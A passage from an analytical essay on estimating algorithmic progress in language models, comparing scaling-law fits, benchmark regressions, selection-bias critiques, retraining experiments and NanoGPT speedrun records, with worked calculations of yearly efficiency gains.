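When compute is split optimally between parameters and tokens, the two rates add up to exactly the saving in compute, because parameters and tokens have equal weight. Ho and colleagues checked this by calculating how much doubling compute would lower the loss at the optimal split. They found that better methods would take 8.6 months to lower it by the same amount. The sum is less informative for a small model trained on many tokens. Nearly all the measured progress is in the use of data, and doubling data efficiency would cut the reducible loss of the 1-billion-parameter model in the table above by only 2%.

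The exponents of 0.068 and 0.040 are far below those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because most of their models used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, where quite different scaling laws have similar slopes. As with capability scores, the two numbers in the division have to come from the same scale. Dividing 0.036 by Hoffmann and colleagues' 0.285 would give only 1.1x a year, but this would be misleading because 0.036 describes the whole loss and 0.285 describes only the part above E.

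### Choosing among specifications

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the formula. Some let the exponents or constants differ between the three collections of text, some allowed progress in only one of the two terms, and some let the exponents change over time, which would alter the slope of the scaling law. The researchers used leave-one-out cross-validation, in which they fitted each version to all the models except one, predicted the result for the omitted model, and repeated this for every model.

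The version they preferred has separate constants for each collection but shared exponents and yearly rates. Another version predicted slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.0485 against 0.0486, but needed two more parameters and gave a different rate of progress for each collection. In the study's conference paper, published later in 2024, the gap is wider, at 0.042 against 0.048.

A formula that predicts loss well in cross-validation can still give the wrong rate of progress. Several versions, including those with changing exponents, explained between 88% and 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Two formulas can predict the same losses but attribute different shares of the improvement to scale and to better methods, in which case cross-validation gives little reason to prefer either.

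### Why the total is steadier than its parts

Later models in the data were mostly larger and trained on more text. Epoch AI notes in its summary of the study that this makes it hard to separate the contribution of better methods from that of scale.

Suppose, to simplify, that model size grows by one log point a year and the parameter term shrinks by 0.10 log points a year. The exponent α and the yearly rate p must then add up to 0.10. If α is 0.05, p is also 0.05, and progress in the use of parameters is 2.7x a year. If α is 0.07, p is 0.03 and progress is 1.5x. If α is 0.09, p is 0.01 and progress is 1.1x. All three pairs fit the trend perfectly, so a researcher can only tell them apart with models that depart from it, such as a large and a small model trained by the same method in the same year.

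The same problem affects the division between parameters and data. When both terms shrink over time, a fit can move some of the yearly decline from one term to the other with little change in the predicted loss. In Ho and colleagues' resamples, p tended to be low when q was high. Neither was statistically distinguishable from zero by itself, but their sum was positive in 95.2% of the resamples.

Estimated total progress is steadier than the split between parameters and data because an error in one part largely offsets an error in the other. If 0.025 of the yearly decline moves from the data term to the parameter term, the share of progress from using parameters better rises from 6% to 61%, but total progress falls only from 2.6x to 2.0x a year. The total still changes because the two exponents differ, and dividing the same yearly decline by the smaller exponent gives more progress.

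Epoch AI later reported this kind of instability in its newsletter essay. Most of the measured progress appeared to come from using data more efficiently, but small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes shifted most of it to parameters. The study is therefore weak evidence about which kind of progress mattered more. The total was much more stable, but it could still be wrong, because the offsetting does not correct an error in the division between scale and better methods.

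### Which interval belongs to which version

The study has been published with several different intervals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* relies on the range of 5 to 14 months, which comes from the first version and reflects only the preferred formula. The yearly factors below are calculated from the halving times.

| Version and formulas included | Median halving time in months | Interval in months | Median yearly factor | Interval for yearly factor |
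|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, preferred formula | 8.4 | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.7x | 1.8x to 6.3x |
| First version, ten best formulas | 7.8 | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 2.9x | 1.6x to 256x |
| Conference version, preferred formula | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9x | 2.1x to 12x |
| Conference version, all main formulas | 7.5 | 1.7 to 22.5 | 3.0x | 1.4x to 130x |

Between the two versions, Ho and colleagues reviewed their data and corrected errors. In their preferred formula, the yearly rate for data barely changed, from 0.036 to 0.038, but the exponent for tokens fell from 0.040 to 0.030. This raised estimated progress in the use of data from 0.90 to 1.27 log points a year, or from 2.5x to 3.6x. Most of the increase came from the exponent, which is so small that a slight change in it has a large effect on the estimate.

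They also began to combine results from a wider set of formulas, since it was uncertain which one is right. The resulting interval for the halving time is given as 1.7 to 22.5 months in the text, labelled a 95% interval, and as 2 to 22 months in the abstract, labelled a 90% interval. Epoch AI now gives the study's result as 3x a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5x to 64x. This range matches the rounded halving times, while the unrounded 1.7 months would give an upper limit of about 130x. Epoch AI also reports that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, but correcting it did not change the numbers much.

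The upper limits are probably much too high. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very short halving times at that end of their intervals. As a check, they made two fixed-level comparisons, which in the conference version gave halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months, or 2.0x and 1.7x a year. Each estimate rests on only a few models, but both are closer to the lower end of the fitted range than to 64x. For language models up to 2023, a rate of about 2x to 4x a year fits this evidence better than the full interval does.

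## Regressions of capability scores on compute and time

Estimates based on loss cover language models up to 2023. Benchmark results exist for many newer models, but within a year or two the best models usually answer nearly everything on a benchmark correctly, so it no longer distinguishes between them. Ho and colleagues built a combined capability score that avoids this problem in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and used it to estimate algorithmic progress.

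### From benchmark results to a yearly rate

The score comes from the statistical model described in the first section, which predicts benchmark results from the gap between an AI model's capability and a benchmark's difficulty. An S-shaped function keeps each prediction between 0% and 100%, and predicts a score of 50% when capability equals difficulty. Two AI models tested on different benchmarks can be compared only if other models were tested on both, so Ho and colleagues dropped any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

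Release dates and compute play no part in this step. Compute comes in afterwards, through the equation

C = k × log F + b,

where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is the compute slope and b is a software term, which is higher for models with better algorithms or data. The logarithm is natural, so k is the gain in score per log point of compute.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from model families, each trained by one developer at several sizes with the same methods and data. Within a family, b should be constant, so differences in score should come from compute. They had enough data for three families, all from Meta, with four models each. The average slope was 0.168, so doubling compute adds about 0.12 units.

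Once k is fixed, b for any model is C − k × log F. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 units a year. Dividing this by k, which is 0.168, gives 1.77 log points, so the compute needed for a given score fell about 6-fold a year. This calculation excludes distilled models, which are trained partly on a larger model's output and so need less compute of their own. Including them and a fourth model family, Alibaba's, changed the estimate to about 5-fold a year.

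| Family | Compute slope | Yearly rise in software term | Yearly fall in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5x | 2x to 10x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4x | 1x to 10x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20x | 7x to 50x |

The paper gives the overall range as 1x to 50x, which Epoch AI later listed as 2x to 50x. These intervals reflect only the scatter of b over time. They leave out the error in each family's slope, which is estimated from four models, so the real uncertainty is larger. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the low slope for LLaMA 3.1 but had no strong reason to exclude it.

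### One dataset, several slopes

Ho and colleagues also used ordinary least squares regression to estimate the compute slope and the yearly software gain at the same time, without sorting models into families. The regression estimates that software adds 0.37 units a year and that the compute required falls 20x a year, with a 95% interval of 7x to 40x for the fall in compute. These estimates imply a compute slope of about 0.12. Compute and software improved together, so their effects are hard to separate in the regression.

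Leaving the date out of the regression has the opposite effect. When Ho and colleagues fitted a single line through all the models with compute estimates, the slope was 0.22, because it also included the effect of software improvements that happened at the same time. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress fell to 2.7x a year, with an interval of 1.1x to 6.5x.

A worked example shows that the slope accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. Suppose the best score rises 0.55 units a year, as Ho and colleagues found, and training compute grows 4.5x a year, or 1.50 log points. The formula a = P/k − g then gives these rates:

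| Compute slope | Units credited to compute | Units left for software | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 22x |
| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 5.9x |
| 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 4.7x |
| 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 2.7x |
| 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 2.2x |

The rows for 0.12, 0.168 and 0.22 are close to the published 20x, 6x and 2.7x. The 0.297 units attributed to software depend on the slope, because a lower slope attributes more of the improvement to software. Holding that figure fixed and changing only the slope that divides it would wrongly give 12x instead of 22x at a slope of 0.12.

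The estimate is less sensitive to compute growth. Epoch AI thought leading developers might keep increasing training compute 5x a year for another year or two. Using 5x instead of 4.5x lowers the central estimate only from 5.9x to 5.3x.

The estimate is more sensitive to the score's growth, ranging from 3.2x to 12x across the 95% interval for that growth. Ho and colleagues also found that the score's growth rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, which would raise the rate from 1.8x to 13x if the slope and compute growth stayed the same. However, their method for detecting accelerations also found one in 38% of simulated datasets that contained none, so I wouldn't rely much on the two separate rates.

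Ho and colleagues' fixed-level comparisons, which used no fitted slope, gave 2x to 400x a year, with a median of 10x across ten overlapping capability bands, each 0.3 units wide. At a slope of 0.168, moving from the bottom of a band to the top would take about six times the compute, so differences within a band can distort the result considerably.

Ho and colleagues also tried the reverse, tracking the best scores among models with similar compute, and found a median gain of 0.4 units a year. Converting that gain into compute again requires the slope, and gives 11x a year at a slope of 0.168 and 28x at 0.12. They consider both direct comparisons less reliable than their main approach and use them as a rough check.

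### Time horizons in place of benchmark scores

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, applied the same formula to a different measure of capability. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates each system's time horizon, which is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate. Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months.

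Whitfill and colleagues assume that the horizon depends on training compute and algorithms only through their product, effective compute. Doubling algorithmic efficiency therefore has the same effect as doubling compute, whatever the size of the model. They also assume a power law, so that each 1% increase in effective compute lengthens the horizon by the same percentage. With k as that percentage and growth in log points,

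growth of horizon = k × (a + g).

They estimated k at 0.454 from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, so doubling compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. With this value, algorithmic progress is 1.265 log points a year, or 3.5x, with a 95% interval from 1.9x to 37x.

A rough reconstruction shows why the range is wide. A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows by 1.19 log points a year. Dividing by a k of 0.454 gives 2.62 log points of effective compute. Subtracting the estimate of 1.265 for algorithms (3.5x a year) leaves 1.35 for training compute, or 3.9x a year. If k were 0.40 and training compute grew at the same rate, algorithmic progress would be 5x a year. METR's researchers also saw signs that the doubling time shortened to about four months in 2024. With k at 0.454 and the same growth in training compute, that would imply algorithmic progress of 25x a year.

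The evidence for the power law is decent but limited. The points for each family lay fairly close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute, with similar slopes, but they levelled off at the top. A single slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after each combination of family and benchmark was given its own starting level.

Whitfill and colleagues suggest this may be because Meta trained the Llama 3 models on the same text regardless of size. To adjust for it, they replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same loss under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law. The fit improved to 95%, and a curve that flattens as compute grows fitted better, at 97%. If the slope falls with scale, 0.454 is too high for the largest models and 3.5x is probably too low.

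The same adjustment makes the low LLaMA 3.1 slope in Ho and colleagues' study harder to explain. Under the scaling laws in the previous section, enlarging a small model trained on a lot of text lowers its loss more than spending the same compute on a balanced mix of parameters and text. The unadjusted LLaMA 3.1 slope should therefore be too high. Correcting for this would lower the slope below 0.12 and raise the estimated rate above 20x.

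The time horizons also depend partly on benchmarks, because Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the horizons for these families from benchmark results. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

### When software quality is correlated with compute

In their 2024 study of loss, Ho and colleagues assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. In *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, Whitfill (2025) objects that some developers have better methods than others, and that this may affect how much compute and data they choose to use. He argues that this problem affects almost every estimate based on existing models.

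Whitfill works out the bias for training text, but the algebra is the same for compute. Suppose a model's score is

score = constant + k × (log F + a × t + e),

where t is time in years and e is how much more efficient the model's software is than the average for its date, in log points. The regression has no data on e. Now suppose that, among models from the same date, e tends to be higher by s log points for each extra log point of compute. A model with one more log point of compute then scores higher by k because of the compute and by k × s because of its better software. The regression credits both to compute, so its slope is k × (1 + s).

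The score's overall growth is still k × (a + g). Dividing that growth by the biased slope and subtracting compute growth gives

estimated rate = (a + g)/(1 + s) − g.

If developers with better software use more compute, s is positive, the slope is too high and the estimated rate is too low. If they use less, s is negative and the estimated rate is too high. For example, if the true rate is 3x a year and compute grows 4.5x a year, the estimated rate is 1.8x a year when s is 0.25 and 7.1x a year when s is −0.25.

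Whitfill sees reasons why the correlation between data and software quality could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers and methods. But a company whose methods are good enough to lead with modest data has less reason to collect more. In a simulation with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, he set the true growth in data efficiency to 0.45 log points a year. The regression estimated 0.165 when the correlation was 0.5, and 0.93 when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed developers differ.

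The claim that progress could be nine times slower comes from comparing two exponents for training text. Experiments that hold the algorithm fixed give about 0.37, while the 2024 study's regression gave about 0.04. If the yearly improvement stays the same, an exponent nine times as large makes the growth rate in log points nine times smaller. Estimated progress in the use of data would then fall from 0.90 log points a year to about 0.10, or from 2.5x to 1.1x.

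Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, and I think it is much too pessimistic. As the previous section explained, the two exponents describe different parts of the loss, so they are not directly comparable. His derivation also rules out selection bias as the full explanation. A regression with this bias still gets the total trend right, and here the loss falls each year by 0.036 plus 0.04 times the growth of training text in log points. If the true exponent were 0.37, text growth of only 12% a year would explain the entire fall. Training text grew much faster than that, so an exponent of 0.37 would imply that developers became worse at using data.

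### Whether slopes from model families solve the problem

Anson Ho, who led both studies, replied to Whitfill in his newsletter essay for Epoch AI and called the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks that the compute needed falls severalfold each year, partly because different methods all suggest rapid progress. His best guess is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, after including the compute used in later stages of training. The agreement between methods is only weak evidence against Whitfill's objection, because most of them use similar data on existing models and could share the same bias.

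Ho's example of two OpenAI models is more useful because it avoids comparing developers. The newer model, gpt-oss-20b, took about the same compute to train as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho converts that gap into progress of 2x to 5x a year using the slope of scores against compute across GPT models. But OpenAI also improved its methods between releases, so the slope is probably too high and the resulting rate too low.

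Estimating the slope within model families answers part of the objection. Models in a family share the same software, so differences between developers cannot bias k. If the true slope is 0.168, the ordinary regression's slope of 0.12 is about a quarter too low. Whitfill's s would then be about −0.27, meaning that models with better software tended to use less compute, and the 20x estimate would be too high. But the evidence for this selection is weak, because random errors in the compute estimates would also lower the regression's slope, and the LLaMA 3.1 family has a slope of 0.12 as well.

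Even a correct slope would not remove all the effects of differences between developers. Ho and colleagues measure the rise in b among the leading models, and the companies that make those models change over time. If a company with average software has the best model at first, and a company with software three times as efficient takes the lead two years later, the change of leader alone would multiply the estimated yearly rate by 1.7. The slopes also come from Meta's models and may not apply to developers with other methods.

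By mid-September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page had no estimate of the yearly rate newer than those in Ho's essay of February 2026. But by then Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) had published a regression that allows for differences between developers, in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* It covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, and measures performance by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, converted to log-odds so that it does not flatten out near 0% and 100%.

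The regression has a term for compute, a term for each of three release periods, and a constant for each of ten major developers. Smaller developers fall into three groups by the average compute of their models, and each group has its own constant. A tenfold increase in compute raises the log-odds by 0.79. Between the earliest period and the latest, shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or about 3.5x a year measured between the midpoints of the two periods. On a difficult mathematics benchmark, the reduction was a factor of 11, or about 4.4x a year.

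Mertens and colleagues found that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. This supports Whitfill's premise that software quality varies between developers at any given time. The evidence that software quality is correlated with compute is much weaker. Developers with larger models appeared less efficient, which would make ordinary regressions overestimate progress, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

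The constants remove only lasting differences between developers. Among models from the major developers, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were still 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and release period. The compute slope is still too high if a company spends more compute on its more promising recipes, and too low if it gives its best recipes to small models. GPT-4.5 fits the second pattern because it used far more compute than most models in the data and was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model, but one model is weak evidence about the industry.

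The 3.5x figure may also miss some progress because it measures improvement shared across developers. Gains that only one company made over the period end up in the unexplained differences between models. The figure is still less vulnerable to Whitfill's objection than the 20x estimate from ordinary least squares, and it falls within the wide range of estimates from the model families. To remove the remaining bias, Whitfill recommends experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or data in which compute varies for reasons unrelated to software quality.

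## Retraining experiments and the effect of scale

Researchers can avoid the bias that Whitfill describes by training the models themselves. They train models with an old method and a new one, using the same text and several levels of compute, and plot loss against compute for each method. Because the researchers choose how much compute each method gets, it cannot depend on how good a developer's software is. They can also estimate a separate slope for each method, whereas most regressions on existing models fit one slope to all the models.

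In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for methods that developers adopted between 2012 and 2023. In a later revision, they lowered their estimate of the total gain from 6,930x to 3,360x.

### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach and colleagues started from a small modern transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models. They replaced one component at a time with an older alternative and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. The components were:

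- the activation function, which determines how each unit of the network responds to its input
- the encoding of word order
- normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range
- the learning-rate schedule
- the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training.

Most of these improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2x. Normalising before each layer instead of after it gave 1.87x, and replacing SGD, an older optimiser, with AdamW gave 1.67x. The common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5%.

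The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains, including the gain from switching to the transformer from the LSTM, an earlier type of network. The product was 21.7x, but comparing the oldest model directly with the newest gave only 7.9x. Multiplying the published gains of separate techniques could therefore overstate the total almost threefold, even if every figure is correct.

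### Two curves with different slopes

The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, was a leading design for language models before the transformer appeared in 2017. It processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before, while a transformer can access every earlier token directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million, using at most about 10^18 FLOP. They subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from each result and fitted a power law to the best results at 10^16 FLOP and above.

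The exponent on compute was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the gap widens as compute grows. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the transformer needed about 10^15 FLOP and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To reach 2.5, the transformer needed about 3 × 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM needed 29 times as much. The first version of the paper gave these ratios as 6.3 and 26.

Gundlach and colleagues also trained a transformer with older versions of four components, including normalisation and the encoding of word order. Its curve had almost the same slope as the modern transformer's. The gains from updating those four components therefore seem to be about the same at every scale tested, while the gain from replacing the LSTM depends on scale.

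The two slopes imply different weights for compute. Cutting reducible loss by 10% requires 3.1 times the compute for a transformer and 4.8 times for an LSTM. A regression that fits a single slope to both kinds of model gives a mixture of the two weights, which depends on how many models of each kind are in the data.

### Extending the curves to larger models

Leading models of 2023 used at least 10,000 times as much compute as these experiments, so any estimate for them relies on extrapolation. To reach the same loss, the LSTM needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the ratio of the two exponents, 0.093/0.067, or 1.39. The gain is the LSTM's compute divided by the transformer's, so it grows as the transformer's compute to the power 0.39.

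A transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP uses about 3.3 million times as much compute as one trained with 3 × 10^16. Raising 3.3 million to the power 0.39 and multiplying by the measured gain of 29 gives about 10,000x. The table shows how much small changes to the exponent affect this result.

| Basis of the extrapolation | Gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP | Power of compute | Gain at 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
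| First version, from its two measured gains | 26x | 0.42 | 14,000x |
| First version, with a lower power | 26x | 0.35 | 5,000x |
| Current version, from its two exponents | 29x | 0.39 | 10,000x |
| Current version, LSTM exponent 0.070 instead of 0.067 | 29x | 0.33 | 4,000x |
| Current version, LSTM exponent 0.064 instead of 0.067 | 29x | 0.45 | 26,000x |

In the last two rows, an error of 0.003 in the LSTM's exponent more than doubles the gain or cuts it by more than half. Errors of that size are easy to make. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better training settings might improve the LSTM's curve. If their settings suited small LSTMs better than large ones, their estimate of the LSTM's exponent is too low, which makes the extrapolated gain too high.

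The length of the training passages could bias the result in the opposite direction. The models trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which gives the transformer little chance to use its ability to look far back in a text. Its advantage might be larger with longer passages.

The transformer's exponent may also not hold at larger scales. It agrees with the range of 0.092 to 0.106 that Gundlach and colleagues cite from another experiment, but it is well below the 0.154 they give for Hoffmann and colleagues' fit to much larger models. Differences in the text and its tokenization could explain the gap. But if the exponent changes with scale, a line fitted to small models will give the wrong gain for large ones.

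Gundlach and colleagues cite an outside study that gives some reason for caution about the size of the transformer's gain. It puts the gain at 20x to 50x around 10^19 FLOP, while extending their own curves to a transformer with that much compute gives about 280x. The comparison is imperfect because their modern transformer also includes later improvements, which gave a gain of about 2.7x when they compared individual training runs. Dividing by 2.7 lowers the 280x to about 100x, still at least twice the outside estimate. There is more support for the finding that the gain grows with scale. They also cite an experiment on speech models in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, although other studies they cite found that changing the architecture made little difference to the slope.

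### What makes up the total

Gundlach and colleagues estimated total progress by combining the extrapolated gain from the transformer with two other sources of improvement. The first is the change in how developers split compute between model size and data, often called Chinchilla rebalancing after Hoffmann and colleagues' model. The second is a group of improvements whose gain does not depend on scale, including mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token.

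| Version and year of the leading models | LSTM to transformer | Chinchilla rebalancing | Scale-independent improvements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, 2023 | 725x | 3.7x | 2.6x | 6,930x |
| First version, 2025 | 846x | nearly 10x | about 2.5x | 21,400x |
| Current version, 2023 | 352x | 3.7x | 2.6x | 3,360x |

In the current version, the transformer accounts for about 72% of the total gain on a log scale and the rebalancing for about 16%. Only 2.6x of the gain is independent of scale, or about 1.09x a year over eleven years. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes also finds that the gains are concentrated. He attributes the gains from better learning algorithms since 2018 to the transformer plus perhaps another 10x.

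Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from rebalancing model size and data instead of measuring it. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a developer who followed that advice would train a model with about 50 billion parameters on only 43 billion tokens. Compared with this model, the best split under Hoffmann and colleagues' published formula gives a gain of 3.7x, or about 2.4x with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit. The calculation assumes that developers followed the older advice, although the recipe behind many models is unknown.

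Using 2.4x for the gain from rebalancing would not change the total. Gundlach and colleagues trained their transformers with a good balance of size and data, then divided out the gain from rebalancing to find what a badly balanced transformer would have achieved. A smaller gain from rebalancing would therefore raise the transformer's figure from 352x to about 540x.

The total of 3,360x equals about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the study's estimates as 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, but their frontier figure is higher than the current version of the study supports. Gundlach and colleagues left better training text (up to 3x, based on earlier studies) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.68x) out of the total because they considered both figures too uncertain.

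Adding both would raise the total to about 17,000x, close to the 22,000x that Gundlach and colleagues take from Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. This only weakly supports the earlier estimate, because Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity analysis gives a range from 485x to 35,860x, or 1.8x to 2.6x a year. The experiments cover only initial training on text, so none of these figures includes gains from later training.

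### Why there is no single rate

When the size of a gain depends on scale, an analyst has to choose the scale at which to measure it. Statisticians face a similar choice with price indices. Suppose a household buys 80 loaves of bread and 20 phone calls at $1 each, and the price of a call then halves. An index that uses these base-year quantities falls by 10%, because the same purchases now cost $90 instead of $100. The household responds by buying 60 loaves and 80 calls. An index that uses these end-year quantities falls by 29%, because the new purchases cost $100 instead of the $140 they would have cost at the old prices. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the household bought more calls when the price fell.

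For algorithmic progress, the level of compute takes the place of the quantities. At the early scale of 10^15 FLOP, replacing the LSTM with the transformer gives a 7.9x gain, or 1.2x a year over eleven years. At 10^23 FLOP, it gives a gain of about 10,000x, or 2.3x a year. Both calculations compare the same two methods and differ only in scale.

The estimated gain also depends on which method's compute the analyst fixes. Davidson and colleagues fix the new method's compute and ask how much more the old one would need to match it, while Gundlach and colleagues fix the old method's compute and ask how much less the new one would need. The two definitions agree if the gain is the same at every scale, but here they differ widely. An LSTM would need about 10,000 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP, while a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 10^23 FLOP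 using about 750 times less.

The extended curves give about 280x if 10^19 FLOP is the transformer's compute, but about 60x if it is the LSTM's, which is much closer to the outside estimate of 20x to 50x. A published gain from a scale-dependent method is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with both a level of compute and the method that uses it.

Estimated progress also depends on which older method is used for comparison. In the first version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases. Their gain over an ordinary transformer stays constant at 2x. The comparison with the LSTM can therefore show rapid progress even if nobody invents a new method during the period.

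Statistical offices reduce a similar problem in price indexes by regularly updating the quantities and linking the yearly changes together. An equivalent measure for AI would credit the transformer with its gain at the scale where developers adopted it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that gain at about 77x for 2017. The measure would not count later increases in the gain as new algorithmic progress. Those increases result from the transformer and the growth of compute together, so the share credited to each depends on how the joint result is divided.

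The distinction matters most for forecasts. In Ho and colleagues' 2024 formula, methods improve with time regardless of what happens to compute. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that efficiency gains may have come largely from the growth of compute, which they put at 4.1x a year for notable models. If so, a slowdown in compute growth would also slow measured algorithmic progress, and developers with small budgets gained much less from the past decade's methods than the largest companies did.

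### Speedruns on small models

Public contests provide evidence on small-scale progress that doesn't depend on a fitted slope. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. METR (2026) counts 77 successive records from 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

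The rules fix the target loss, the training text and the hardware (a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips). They also limit the model to about 124 million active parameters, roughly the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Contestants can therefore improve only by using fewer tokens, using fewer operations per token, or making the chips carry out those operations faster.

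The improvement is 6.5x a year when measured from the start of the contest. But the contest started from an old recipe, and many early records came from adding techniques that researchers had already published. METR attributes a 6.7x speedup to ideas that contestants imported directly, 3.0x to ideas they adapted and 1.6x to ideas they invented. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) therefore spreads the gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6x a year.

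The table shows four ways to describe progress on models like GPT-2. The yearly rates in the first and last rows are calculated from the totals.

| What the estimate measures | Period | Total gain | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time within the contest | May 2024 to March 2026 | 31x | 6.5x |
| Operations, with the same text and model size | 2019 to 2026 | about 30x | 1.6x |
| Operations, with better text and better use of it | 2019 to 2026 | about 300x | 2.2x |
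| Training time on fixed hardware | 2019 to 2026 | 707x | 2.6x |

The 707-fold figure is Whitfill's, and Cunningham and colleagues use a rounded 700-fold fall in training time as a simple measure of algorithmic efficiency. However, the figure includes gains from making chips work faster, for example by using less precise arithmetic. Those gains shorten training without reducing the number of operations, so they don't count as algorithmic progress when it is measured as a saving in FLOP. According to METR, Whitfill's analysis gives an annual improvement in operations of about 1.6x to 1.7x, similar to Gundlach's. That amounts to roughly 30-fold over seven years and leaves a factor of about 20 for everything else.

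Gundlach estimates much smaller gains from running operations faster, only 1.1x during the contest. For the earlier period, he compares the cost of training the largest GPT-2, up to $50,000 in 2019, with $672 for a reproduction in 2024. Adjusting for chips that were about ten times cheaper to use and a run that needed about a third of the operations leaves a factor of about 2.25. This is another residual, and he warns that errors in the prices or in the assumed amount of training could be as large as fourfold. The yearly saving in operations is therefore better supported than the total fall in training time.

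The speedrun rate implies faster progress than the retraining experiments over 2019 to 2023, the only years that both estimates cover, with a total gain of 6.77x compared with 2.85x. The annual rates are very close, at 1.6x for the speedrun and 1.58x for Gundlach's interpolation from the experiments for models trained with about 10^18 FLOP, but the experimental rate covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch to the transformer. The 1.58x rate is also based on a total gain of 155x, whereas the first version of the experimental paper gave a gain of only 20x at 10^18 FLOP, or 1.3x a year.

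Gundlach suggests that contestants may have tuned their methods to the benchmark and that the experiments may have missed some innovations. The pace of a contest also depends on how much effort people put into it. METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Progress on a research problem could therefore be faster when it is the subject of a popular contest.

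The speedrun provides only limited evidence about larger models. Its gains look similar at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly larger for the smaller models, so they don't grow with scale the way Gundlach and colleagues found the transformer's advantage over the LSTM does. This is unsurprising, since contestants start from a transformer and the size limit rules out methods that only help larger models. Some of their tricks probably work only at small scale, as the contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has acknowledged. Others, such as the optimiser Muon, have proved useful in much larger language models. Muon was introduced in the third record and later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

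## Inputs that estimates leave out: data quality, borrowed compute and post-training

Commercial developers, unlike speedrun contestants, can change their training text. Besides using more compute, they buy better data, train new models on the output of existing ones, add more training stages, and let finished models work longer on each answer. Most estimates of algorithmic progress leave out at least some of these inputs.

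An input left out has a weight of zero, so any gain from its growth counts as algorithmic progress. Suppose an omitted input grows by x log points a year and each log point adds m points to a capability score. With k as the compute slope, the estimate becomes

estimated rate = true rate + (m/k) × x,

with both rates in log points. An important input that stays constant therefore causes no error, and neither does a fast-growing input that has no effect on the score. If the omitted input grows 3.5x a year and a log point of it is worth a third as much as a log point of compute, the estimated yearly factor is about 1.5 times too high.

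This assumes that the analyst has the right compute slope. If models with more compute also have more of the omitted input, a regression attributes part of that input's effect to compute. Whitfill describes the same bias for software quality.

### Better text and better algorithms

Scaling laws measure data by the number of tokens, so a token of spam counts as much as one from a textbook. Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed most progress to better use of data, but their formula cannot distinguish whether models learned more from each token or were trained on better tokens.

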